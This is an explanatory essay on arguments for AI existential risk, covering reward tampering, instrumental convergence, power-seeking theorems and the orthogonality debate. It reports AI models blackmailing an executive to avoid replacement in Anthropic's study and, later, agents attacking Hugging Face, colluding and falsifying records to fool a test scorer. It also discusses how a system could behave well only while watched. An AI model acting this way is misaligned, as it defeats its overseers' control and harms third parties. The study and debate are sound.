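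Changes to the design could also help. Cohen and colleagues discuss five and have concerns about all of them:

- An agent could care only about the very near future, so that no long scheme would pay.
- It could imitate people without maximising anything.
- It could choose at random from the better actions that a person might take, instead of searching for the very best, a method known as quantilisation.
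- It could be averse to risk and stay away from unfamiliar plans.
- It could infer people's goals from their behaviour, as in an assistance game.

*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, studies when an agent has a reason to tamper. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, sets out one remedy, which is for the agent to judge future plans by its current reward function. The agent might foresee that rewriting the function would bring higher scores later, but those scores would come from a different function, so they don't count in its current judgment. For much the same reason, a loving parent would refuse a pill that would make them happy to neglect their children. The remedy removes the motive to rewrite the reward function, but it doesn't stop the agent from fooling the camera if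 the function refers only to what the camera sees. To prevent that, the designers would have to write a function about the world itself, which brings back the problem of specifying what people want.

### Success at whose objectives?

Russell thinks the alignment problem starts with how AI researchers define intelligence. He argues that for most of the field's history, they took the idea that people are intelligent if their actions achieve their objectives, and applied it to machines. Engineers then gave a machine an objective and made it as good as possible at achieving it. He proposes that we instead judge a machine by how beneficial it is, meaning how far we can expect its actions to achieve our objectives.

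The planning program that closed every clinic in the town was the best possible planner by its own objective, but it did worse than the weak program at giving residents what they wanted. Greater skill at earning the specified reward can only raise a machine's rating on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it can make the machine worse by Russell's standard. Under Russell's standard, a developer who reports that a new model is better at pursuing its goals has therefore not yet shown that the model is an improvement.

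In Russell's standard, as in an assistance game, the objectives stay in people's heads, so no test can compute the machine's score by adding up known rewards, as one could in principle for Υ. A developer who wanted a number would have to ask people whether they were satisfied, and an agent that maximised positive answers could succeed by faking them.

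## Why would a misaligned goal be a danger to humanity and not just a fault?

According to the third step of the standard argument, a capable AI system with the wrong goal would have reason to stop people from repairing it, because the repair would get in the way of that goal. A lift that keeps stopping at the wrong floor does nothing to stop an engineer from switching it off and replacing a part. If a misaligned AI system behaved like the lift, people could correct each problem as they noticed it, and misalignment would be an expensive nuisance.

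### Goals that help with almost any other goal

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it as instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow lists the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects intelligent agents to share: staying in existence, keeping their final goals, improving their own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

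A system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of π has reason to avoid being switched off or given a new goal, such as composing music, because it would then calculate few or no further digits. It also has reason to improve its algorithm and acquire more computers, because both would produce digits faster. A system whose goal was to cure diseases would have much the same reasons, since they don't depend on anything special about π. Bostrom concludes that even the π system would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. This would endanger people, who might threaten the system and whose bodies and farmland are resources.

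Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories, and it kills everyone because people could interfere and because their atoms are useful. Nobody expects this particular catastrophe. He chose a dull goal to show that a system could kill everyone without being hostile to people.

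The argument that a misaligned goal endangers humanity is strongest for a goal that a system can always pursue further, such as making "as many as possible" of something, and much weaker for one it can finish. Gallow describes a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would just delay the delivery.

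### A small model of the off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the idea a mathematical form. It models the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and an optimal agent follows whatever course of action earns the most reward.

A hypothetical agent will end up permanently in one of four states: sorting mail, mapping caves, writing poems or being off. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it should head for the state with the highest reward. If we know nothing about its goal, each state has a one in four chance of being the best, so the agent would do best to stay on under three goals in four. With a thousand end states, only one of which is off, the same would be true of 999 goals in a thousand.

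The theorem starts with any assignment of rewards to states and considers every way of reshuffling them, so it does not need to assume that each state is equally likely to be the best. If four states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements, and the off state has the highest reward in only six of them. Even if designers deliberately started from an arrangement in which off is best, most of its reshuffled versions would favour some other state.

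Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's current state.
- V(s) is the most total reward it can earn from there.
- R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the definition subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it.
- E is the average over the goals the agent might have.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next step compared with this one. The fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

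If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A very patient agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of about 2/3, because it can take the better one. With three to choose from, its power is about 3/4. Staying on gives an agent more power because it keeps more options open.

The theorem also applies to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, a ghost will kill the player if he goes left, while going right leaves thousands of possible outcomes open. Most reward functions make it better to go right, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

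### What the theorem leaves open

The result about shutdown applies to patient agents. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no general reason to keep its options open. Even for patient agents, power isn't always worth having. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the move that brings more power is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

The theorem also describes optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Real systems usually observe only part of their environment, and training rarely makes them optimal. The CoinRun agent ran past coins because of what its training had reinforced, and nobody could have predicted that by counting the reward functions it might have had. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic settings, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent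 systems will seek power.

The model doesn't represent people either. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that nobody has a formal account of when an agent that seeks power will take it from others. Finally, the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers work hard to avoid most of them.

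### Would an agent pursue everything that would help it?

In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that certain things would help most agents, so most agents will probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he will not try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that acquiring power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes that we know something about the system's desires.

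To see what follows without such knowledge, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. Sia may care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, she might not want to take time off from calculating π to deal with humanity. When she has two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either. When she has more, he finds three biases.

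Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, so it is seldom extreme. An option whose outcome is certain can be very good or very bad by her standards, so it is more likely to be the best one available. But this doesn't obviously make her more likely to harm humanity, because a plan to get rid of people would depend on how they reacted, which is hard to predict.

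She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can later choose between prizes A and B, while if she changes them, her new desires will make her take A. The three possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. Each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she has a two in three chance of keeping her desires.

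For the same reason, she leans towards choices that lead to more choices, which agrees with the four-state example. But Gallow points out that having more choices is not the same as surviving. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same decision again. Playing can lead to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play, even though it may kill her.

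He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources. He concludes that instrumental reasoning at best weakly supports Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

Others have challenged particular items. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor and skips her medical exams hasn't failed to pursue her goal, because she no longer has it. This is a fair point about what rationality requires, but a system that evaluates its future by its present goals will usually want to keep them whether or not rationality demands it. Bales and colleagues report the legal scholar Peter Salib's objection to counting self-improvement as a shared goal. An AI might have an alignment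 problem of its own, being unable to control what its improved successor wanted, and so might decide not to build one.

Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument relies on the claim that power promotes most goals, so it needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Sharadin considers two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the conclusion that a misaligned AI would be dangerous.

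### How much do random desires tell us?

Gallow's conclusion counts against the claim that catastrophe is the default, but it does not show that building an agent with random desires would be safe. He proves that in a choice among n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one that random desires favour. If Sia, his agent with random desires, had three options and one was to disempower humanity, the probability that she would choose it would be at least a quarter. With ten options, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2 per cent.

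However, nobody intends to build one. Bales and colleagues note that developers, technology and training data all constrain the goals of real systems, so they advise asking whether power would help with those particular goals. Their advice is meant for Gallow as well as the people he criticises.

Training shapes an AI system's goals, so they are not random, and this could make the danger larger or smaller. Training gives language models a great deal of evidence about what people value, which randomly chosen goals would not reflect. But companies also want agents that will run a business or carry out research for months, and being switched off would interrupt that work. A system trained for it could learn to value continued operation and money more than the average agent with random goals would.

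### From useful power to the disempowerment of humanity

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the objection further by arguing that even if many agents would pursue power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he is glad to receive his salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks most others would find the job unappealing.

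The argument needs a claim that Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. People usually support this claim by saying that AI systems will be misaligned, but Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or want something else so strongly that it outweighed the harm.

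Thorstad doubts that current training leads to anything so extreme. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He accepts that small game-playing agents learn the wrong goals, but thinks that a model trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make such serious mistakes.

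Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state that seeks power does not usually destroy all its competitors, perhaps partly because it places at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

Thorstad then gives three reasons why the theorem of Turner and colleagues cannot fill the gap. One is that, although the theorem may show that a system with the goal of disempowering people would resist shutdown, it does not show that systems are likely to have that goal. An agent could seek power, as the theorem defines it, to save the whales.

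Thorstad also describes a simple remedy. Developers could replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's reasoning most agents would go there. Thorstad agrees with the objection that a clever agent would see Dreamland as no better than being off, but if so, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

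His last objection concerns the reshuffling of rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We could swap the values he gives to those two outcomes, and add blackmail and murder to the list so that most arrangements favoured a crime. This would not show that he was likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random. The same is true of a system whose training teaches it about morality.

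### How good are these objections?

Thorstad's objections to the theorem succeed. We learn little about a trained system by counting possible goals unless training could easily have produced most of them. But the informal argument that AI systems would resist shutdown does not rely on counting. A system with the goal of keeping a factory running has reason to avoid both the off switch and Dreamland, because either would stop it from doing so. This argument still requires evidence that real systems will have lasting goals about the outside world.

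GPT-4o's refusal is weaker evidence because a system can understand an objection and still give it little weight, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes seemed to do in the UK tests.

The comparison with people who would not rob a bank is reassuring only if AI systems care about other people as Thorstad does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a strong optimiser will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out for any gain in what it includes. A system that gives too little weight to the people in its way can sacrifice them even if it does not find world domination appealing.

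The disagreement is therefore largely about how much weight future systems will give to people's interests and authority. Thorstad is right that the standard argument often assumes an answer, but nobody has shown that the weight will always be high enough.

### Why greater ability makes a fault harder to correct

The necessary weight also depends on how capable the system is, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a system values finishing its project at 100. If it lets people switch it off, they will finish part of the project themselves, which it values at 20. If it resists and fails, it gets nothing. Resisting also has a cost, c, which is the weight the system gives to not overriding people. If its chance of success is p, it will resist when

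100p − c > 20

| Weight on not overriding people, c | The system resists if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 80% |
| 80 or more | It never resists |

A system with c = 30 obeys every shutdown order while it is weak, so developers who test it then see nothing wrong. Its record is the same as that of a system with c = 80, which would obey at any level of ability. If the system with c = 30 later becomes capable enough to raise its chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent, it starts to resist, although its goals have not changed.

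Real systems may not weigh their options like this, and people may train a system to accept shutdown whatever its chances of resisting. But if a system does reason this way, its obedience depends partly on whether people can enforce it. An engineer dealing with an ordinary fault does not have to consider whether the machine is cooperating only until it has a better chance to resist.

Ability also helps a system reach a position where it could resist successfully. Bales and colleagues suggest that superintelligent systems might run sophisticated misinformation campaigns, make money on the stock market or develop new military technology. A system that understood its developers' tests could behave well during them. It could also, without deceiving anyone, make itself so useful that switching it off would be expensive.

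### What else would have to go wrong?

A capable system with a goal of avoiding shutdown could pose an existential risk to humanity only if people deployed such systems widely or one spread by itself. If it runs on one company's computers and has no way to leave them, its developers can cut the power. Wide deployment is likely if the systems are profitable, and many copies might then share the same hidden fault, as every car of one model may have the same bad brakes.

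The systems would have to act faster than people could respond. Some human decisions, such as whether a country should shut down the software that runs its banks, could take weeks. Software can take thousands of actions in that time, but many plans also depend on slower steps. An AI that needed factories would have to wait months for them to be built, which would give people time to notice.

A misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe only if human responses also failed. People would have warning signs, initial control of the physical world and probably help from other AI systems. Those systems might not share the fault, and some might be nearly as capable. But competing companies and governments may ignore warnings or be unwilling to stop before their rivals do. The catastrophe would be existential only if the failure were permanent.

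Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, and instrumental convergence supports only some of them. It gives a capable system a reason to hide its intentions and spread, which would make human responses more likely to fail, but it is not evidence of how quickly anyone can build a factory.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether 16 models from several developers would act against their employer to protect themselves or their goals. Each model was put in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of trials.

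This looks like instrumental convergence, since a model cannot pursue its assigned goal after it is replaced. But some models also used blackmail when they were told that their replacement would share their goal. A model that valued staying in operation only as a means to its goal would have no reason to do this. The models may have valued staying in operation for its own sake, or they may have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. Both explanations differ from what Omohundro and Bostrom described, though either would be a problem in practice.

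The researchers also built the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way out. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive about 55 per cent of the time when it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. Its stated belief may not have caused the difference, but the gap makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting. The researchers knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. The tests therefore show that these models, now more than a year old, could choose a harmful way to avoid being replaced, but not how often they would face that choice.

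### The attack on Hugging Face

A year later, AI agents harmed a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when agents that were supposed to work in isolation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

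OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Those that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that a mistake in the test had made impossible. They soon had the answers they needed to submit, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

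The attack grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues found that it "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a wish to steal answer keys. The agents' reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified parts of their own work records, though only on a small scale.

The agents behaved in several ways that the theory predicts. Trying to pass a test led them to seek information, access to other computers and ways to conceal what they had done. Agents with many different tasks came to pursue the same instrumental goals. They attacked Hugging Face as a possible means to their goals, not out of hostility. More than 50 agents had found the message board within hours of its first message.

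The incident also supports the idea that AI systems could gain power through numbers, without any single system being superintelligent. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that, so the behaviour does not fully fit the simple picture in which each system maximises its own reward.

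In other respects, the case falls well short of the theory. The agents' final goals varied only in a narrow sense, because nearly all the agents wanted to satisfy the same scorer. The investigators describe them as motivated by success on a test, not by survival or lasting control over people. The agents also had no realistic prospect of keeping power. Many of their runs ended on July 12, but the investigators do not know why so many stopped at once, so this isn't good evidence that people could have halted a more determined group.

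The findings about motive are also less certain than the number of messages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to their own AI agents. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". A model's written reasoning may not fully reveal why it acted. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

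Similar misbehaviour has occurred outside this one test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. Nobody can turn that number into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

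In terms of the earlier calculation, these agents gave too little weight to the limits people had set. This is a serious finding about behaviour that is common among capable models, but we cannot infer from it how much weight they would give to human lives. A person who cheats in an exam, and even breaks into an office to learn how the examiners mark it, may still be unwilling to hurt anyone for a better grade.

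## Does the argument use "intelligence" in two different senses?

According to the orthogonality thesis, we cannot count on a much more intelligent AI system to give more weight to human lives. Many people expect that it would, because it would understand better than we do why those lives matter. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", which means that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal.

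Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", which is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by booking his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

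Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes that "taken literally", it is false. An agent that wants above all to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. He therefore makes a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, except goals that are unmanageably complex or refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also thinks the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency".

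He supports it by asking what someone who disagreed would have to believe. Suppose no highly capable agent could have the final goal of counting grains of sand. Then a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. No form of reinforcement learning could produce one either, and the society could not organise itself to count sand efficiently. According to a note on the online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, the paper is meant to make people give reasons for assuming that a clever AI would work out the right morality.

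### Possible or likely?

Armstrong's argument shows at most that a very capable system with a terrible goal could exist. The standard argument needs more, because it is about systems that people have a serious chance of building. Similarly, someone skilled at opening locks could use that skill for burglary or for honest work, but we can't infer from this how many locksmiths are burglars. To find out, we would have to look at who becomes a locksmith and what happens to those who steal.

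The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect a system's goals to be a random draw from all possible goals. If they were, very few systems would have goals that people could live with. Armstrong expects developers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and says that the thesis is mainly useful to them as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

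Bostrom makes a claim about likelihood when he writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. The claim needs separate evidence, and it looks weaker now than it did in 2012 because language models learn a lot about human values before anyone gives them a task.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that wisdom does not come automatically with intelligence, and notes that sycophancy and unsafe use of tools have persisted while language models have become much more capable. This is some evidence that greater ability alone will not fix bad behaviour. It does not show that ability and behaviour are unrelated, because a fault can persist and still become rarer.

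### The charge of equivocation

An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning partway through. Every bank lends money, and a river has two banks, but it does not follow that a river has two lenders.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find that their two-premise version of the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. One premise is the orthogonality thesis. The other, which they call the "singularity claim", is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

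They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is plausible for general intelligence, the ability to perform well across the full range of human cognitive tasks, because superintelligence is a greater degree of that ability. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals one has, because an agent can use that ability without questioning the goal. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in this instrumental sense, as does Russell.

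Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for the instrumental part. A superintelligent system would also have other abilities, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and these might limit which goals it could keep.

### Can one meaning serve for both premises?

Müller and Cannon first read "intelligence" as general intelligence throughout the argument, which makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful. A woman whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend her life, and stop. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. A defender of the thesis would have to say that such an intellect could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon object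 that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Müller and Cannon then try reading "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence throughout, which puts the singularity claim in doubt. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely good at reaching its goal but threatens nobody, because it deals with nothing beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a more dangerous chess computer, which works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and perhaps no humans in the way. To reach these conclusions, it has to look beyond the game, which Müller and Cannon call widening the frame. An adult widens the frame when she lets a small child win at chess because she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy it.

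Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for the best way to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out which problem matters now and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think an AI would have to be more like the general to threaten humanity. But if it can realise that the electricity supply is relevant to chess, they see no reason why it could not also realise that it should ask whether chess is worth playing.

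Their last illustration is a vastly improved AlphaGo. If the standard argument is right, this system can have thoughts such as these:

- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- Its chances improve the more it dominates the world.
- It should kill all humans, because that would make winning more likely.

Müller and Cannon list ten other thoughts that the system supposedly cannot have, including that an honest win is more honourable than a bribed one, that world domination may involve suffering, that people should keep their promises, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. They doubt that any notion of intelligence is broad enough to allow the dangerous thoughts and narrow enough to exclude these ten.

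### Relativism and weakness of will

A defender could save the argument by assuming that any goal is as good as any other, so that even a generally intelligent system could not find a better goal by reflecting. Müller and Cannon accept that this relativism would make the premises compatible, but they say that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended it. They add that a relativist could call human extinction a "risk" only by the standards of her own ethics, and could not discuss it with anyone whose ethics welcomed it. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is sceptical about objective morality himself but still argues about ethical questions almost every day.

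The other assumption is that a system could know what it ought to do without being motivated to do it, like a smoker who knows that she ought to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral motivation, and David Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Müller and Cannon say that the assumption needs a defence, and that anyone who could defend it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They also ask whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. But an AI can lack moral motivation and still have other motivations, such as the Go player's goal of winning.

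Bostrom does not rely on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent could have some other desire strong enough to override them.

Müller and Cannon think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they do not conclude that AI is safe. They also accept that they may have made a mistake.

### Would a system give up its final goal?

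Häggström replies that the whole argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He considers four claims that a defender of the orthogonality thesis might make about reflection, and rejects two of them. He argues that a superintelligent system must be able to reflect on its goals, or it would not be superintelligent, and that it must act on any goal it adopts, because an AI's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal. His case depends on the remaining claim, that it would reflect but almost never change its mind.

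Suppose a system whose final goal is to make paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It still judges "better" by the number of paperclips, so it compares how many would exist if it kept its goal with how many would exist if it switched. Keeping the goal usually produces more. On this account, choosing a final goal is a planning problem like any other, and instrumental intelligence is enough to solve it.

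Such a system could still change its goal in unusual circumstances. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures it and demands that it adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The system changes its goal at once, because that leads to more paperclips.

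The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not set aside its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal all along would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. He suggests that people change their goals readily because they do not know their final goals, or may not have any, so their flexibility need not be a sign of greater intelligence.

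Häggström's reply answers the charge that a highly intelligent agent could not keep a terrible goal, but only for an agent whose final goal is clear and fixed. The language models in the experiments described earlier did not obviously have such a goal. A system with many vague and conflicting aims might revise them much as people do, and we cannot tell from the reply which kind of system developers will build.

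### Considering a moral claim and acting on it

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the list of thoughts that the Go player supposedly cannot have. Calling a thought accessible to a system could mean that the system can consider whether the thought is true, or that it can conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligent system can consider anything that people can, so it can consider all ten thoughts. It would not necessarily accept them, because greater intelligence also makes a system better at rejecting falsehoods. For instance, it would be less likely than a child to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

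One of the ten thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. This is false if "utility" means the number of Go games the system wins. Holding everything else equal includes holding the number of wins equal, so killing everyone has zero utility.

The table applies Häggström's distinction to four of the ten thoughts and adds the question of whether accepting each thought would change what the system does.

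| Thought | Can the system consider it? | Would it accept it? | Would that change its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World domination may involve suffering | Yes | Yes, as a fact about people | Only if suffering affects its chance of winning |
| Killing all humans has negative utility | Yes | No, if utility means games won | If utility means human welfare, it could accept this and carry on |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Yes | Probably, since inconsistent aims could cost it games | Perhaps, by removing conflicts between its aims |
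| Some things are more important than winning at Go | Yes | Only if there are moral facts that it can discover | Only if knowing them also motivates it |

The same distinction came up when the two philosophers posted their paper online and asked for criticism. A reader who believes in objective moral facts pointed out that the orthogonality thesis concerns a system's goals, not its beliefs about ethics, so an AI could know its plan was morally wrong and carry it out anyway. The philosophers replied that they interpreted the thesis to mean that a system cannot even consider ethical questions. Bostrom's paper supports the reader, because it allows for an agent whose desires override its moral beliefs.

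Another reader asked people to imagine being alone in a simulation, where the other "people" feel nothing, while the rest of humanity is locked in secret prisons. Everyone will go free if white wins a certain game of Go and be tortured forever if black wins. A decent person would bribe the black player to lose, refuse to be turned off, and ignore complaints that bribery is dishonourable. She could still think about ethics as well as before. She would be single-minded because she cared about humanity, just as a Go-playing AI would be because it cared about Go.

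Others cited AIXI, the ideal reward-maximising agent, as an example of a superintelligence with a fixed goal. The philosophers replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so it does not show that a system could reason about its goals and still keep them. That is fair, but in theory AIXI would outperform people across a vast range of tasks without this ability, which makes it harder to argue that purely instrumental intelligence must be narrow.

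The philosophers had originally meant the singularity claim to say that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control. A reader replied that most people who worry about existential risk claim only that it could be. The philosophers agreed that the argument might not need certainty and would then be structured differently. The reader also noted that a system might eventually come to care about conscious beings through reasoning, but only long after it had killed them all.

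### What if there are moral facts?

Häggström concedes most on this question. Someone could define "negative utility" without mentioning the system's goals, for instance as a greater number of violations of the Ten Commandments. The Go player might agree that killing everyone would violate them more often, and still not care. To guarantee that a sufficiently intelligent system would care, three contested claims in philosophy all have to be true:

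- Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (Häggström calls this moral cognitivism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (moral internalism).

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He accepts that if it is true, most of his reasoning about goals fails, since the paperclip system would give up its goal once it learned what was right. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because it assumed that a system can have a stable final goal of any kind, which the Tall Order denies.

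Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could survive even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might plan superbly but lack some other faculty needed to understand those facts. This is consistent with his definition of intelligence, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks we learn moral facts with the same abilities we use to learn about physics.

The Tall Order would not necessarily keep people safe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a system that obeyed it would have reason to replace us with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once suggested a compromise that would devote nearly all of the accessible universe to pleasure and leave the Milky Way to humanity. Müller and Cannon also allow that human extinction might be the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate that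 position.

Häggström responds by treating the Tall Order as uncertain. Suppose someone gives it a 30 per cent chance of being true, thinks we would be completely safe if it is true, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it is false. Her overall estimate should be 0.7 × 10, or 7 per cent. Moral realism therefore makes the risk negligible only for someone who is almost certain of all three claims and also believes the true morality protects humanity. Häggström, who is sceptical of the Tall Order, puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

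### Can knowledge and values come apart in a language model?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no real mind could keep its knowledge apart from its values. He defines values broadly, as criteria for ranking some options above others, and thinks that an intelligent agent needs them in order to see what is relevant. Without them it would face the frame problem, which is that there are far too many possible consequences to examine. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider

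30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. In animals, evolution has supplied the filter. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has learned anything about poison.

Language models get their filter from human writing. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, and a model avoids searching through them by choosing plausible next words. Heylighen argues that what counts as plausible reflects the values as well as the knowledge of the people who wrote the training texts. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce a word like "wrong". Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will not suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible step. He concludes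 that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

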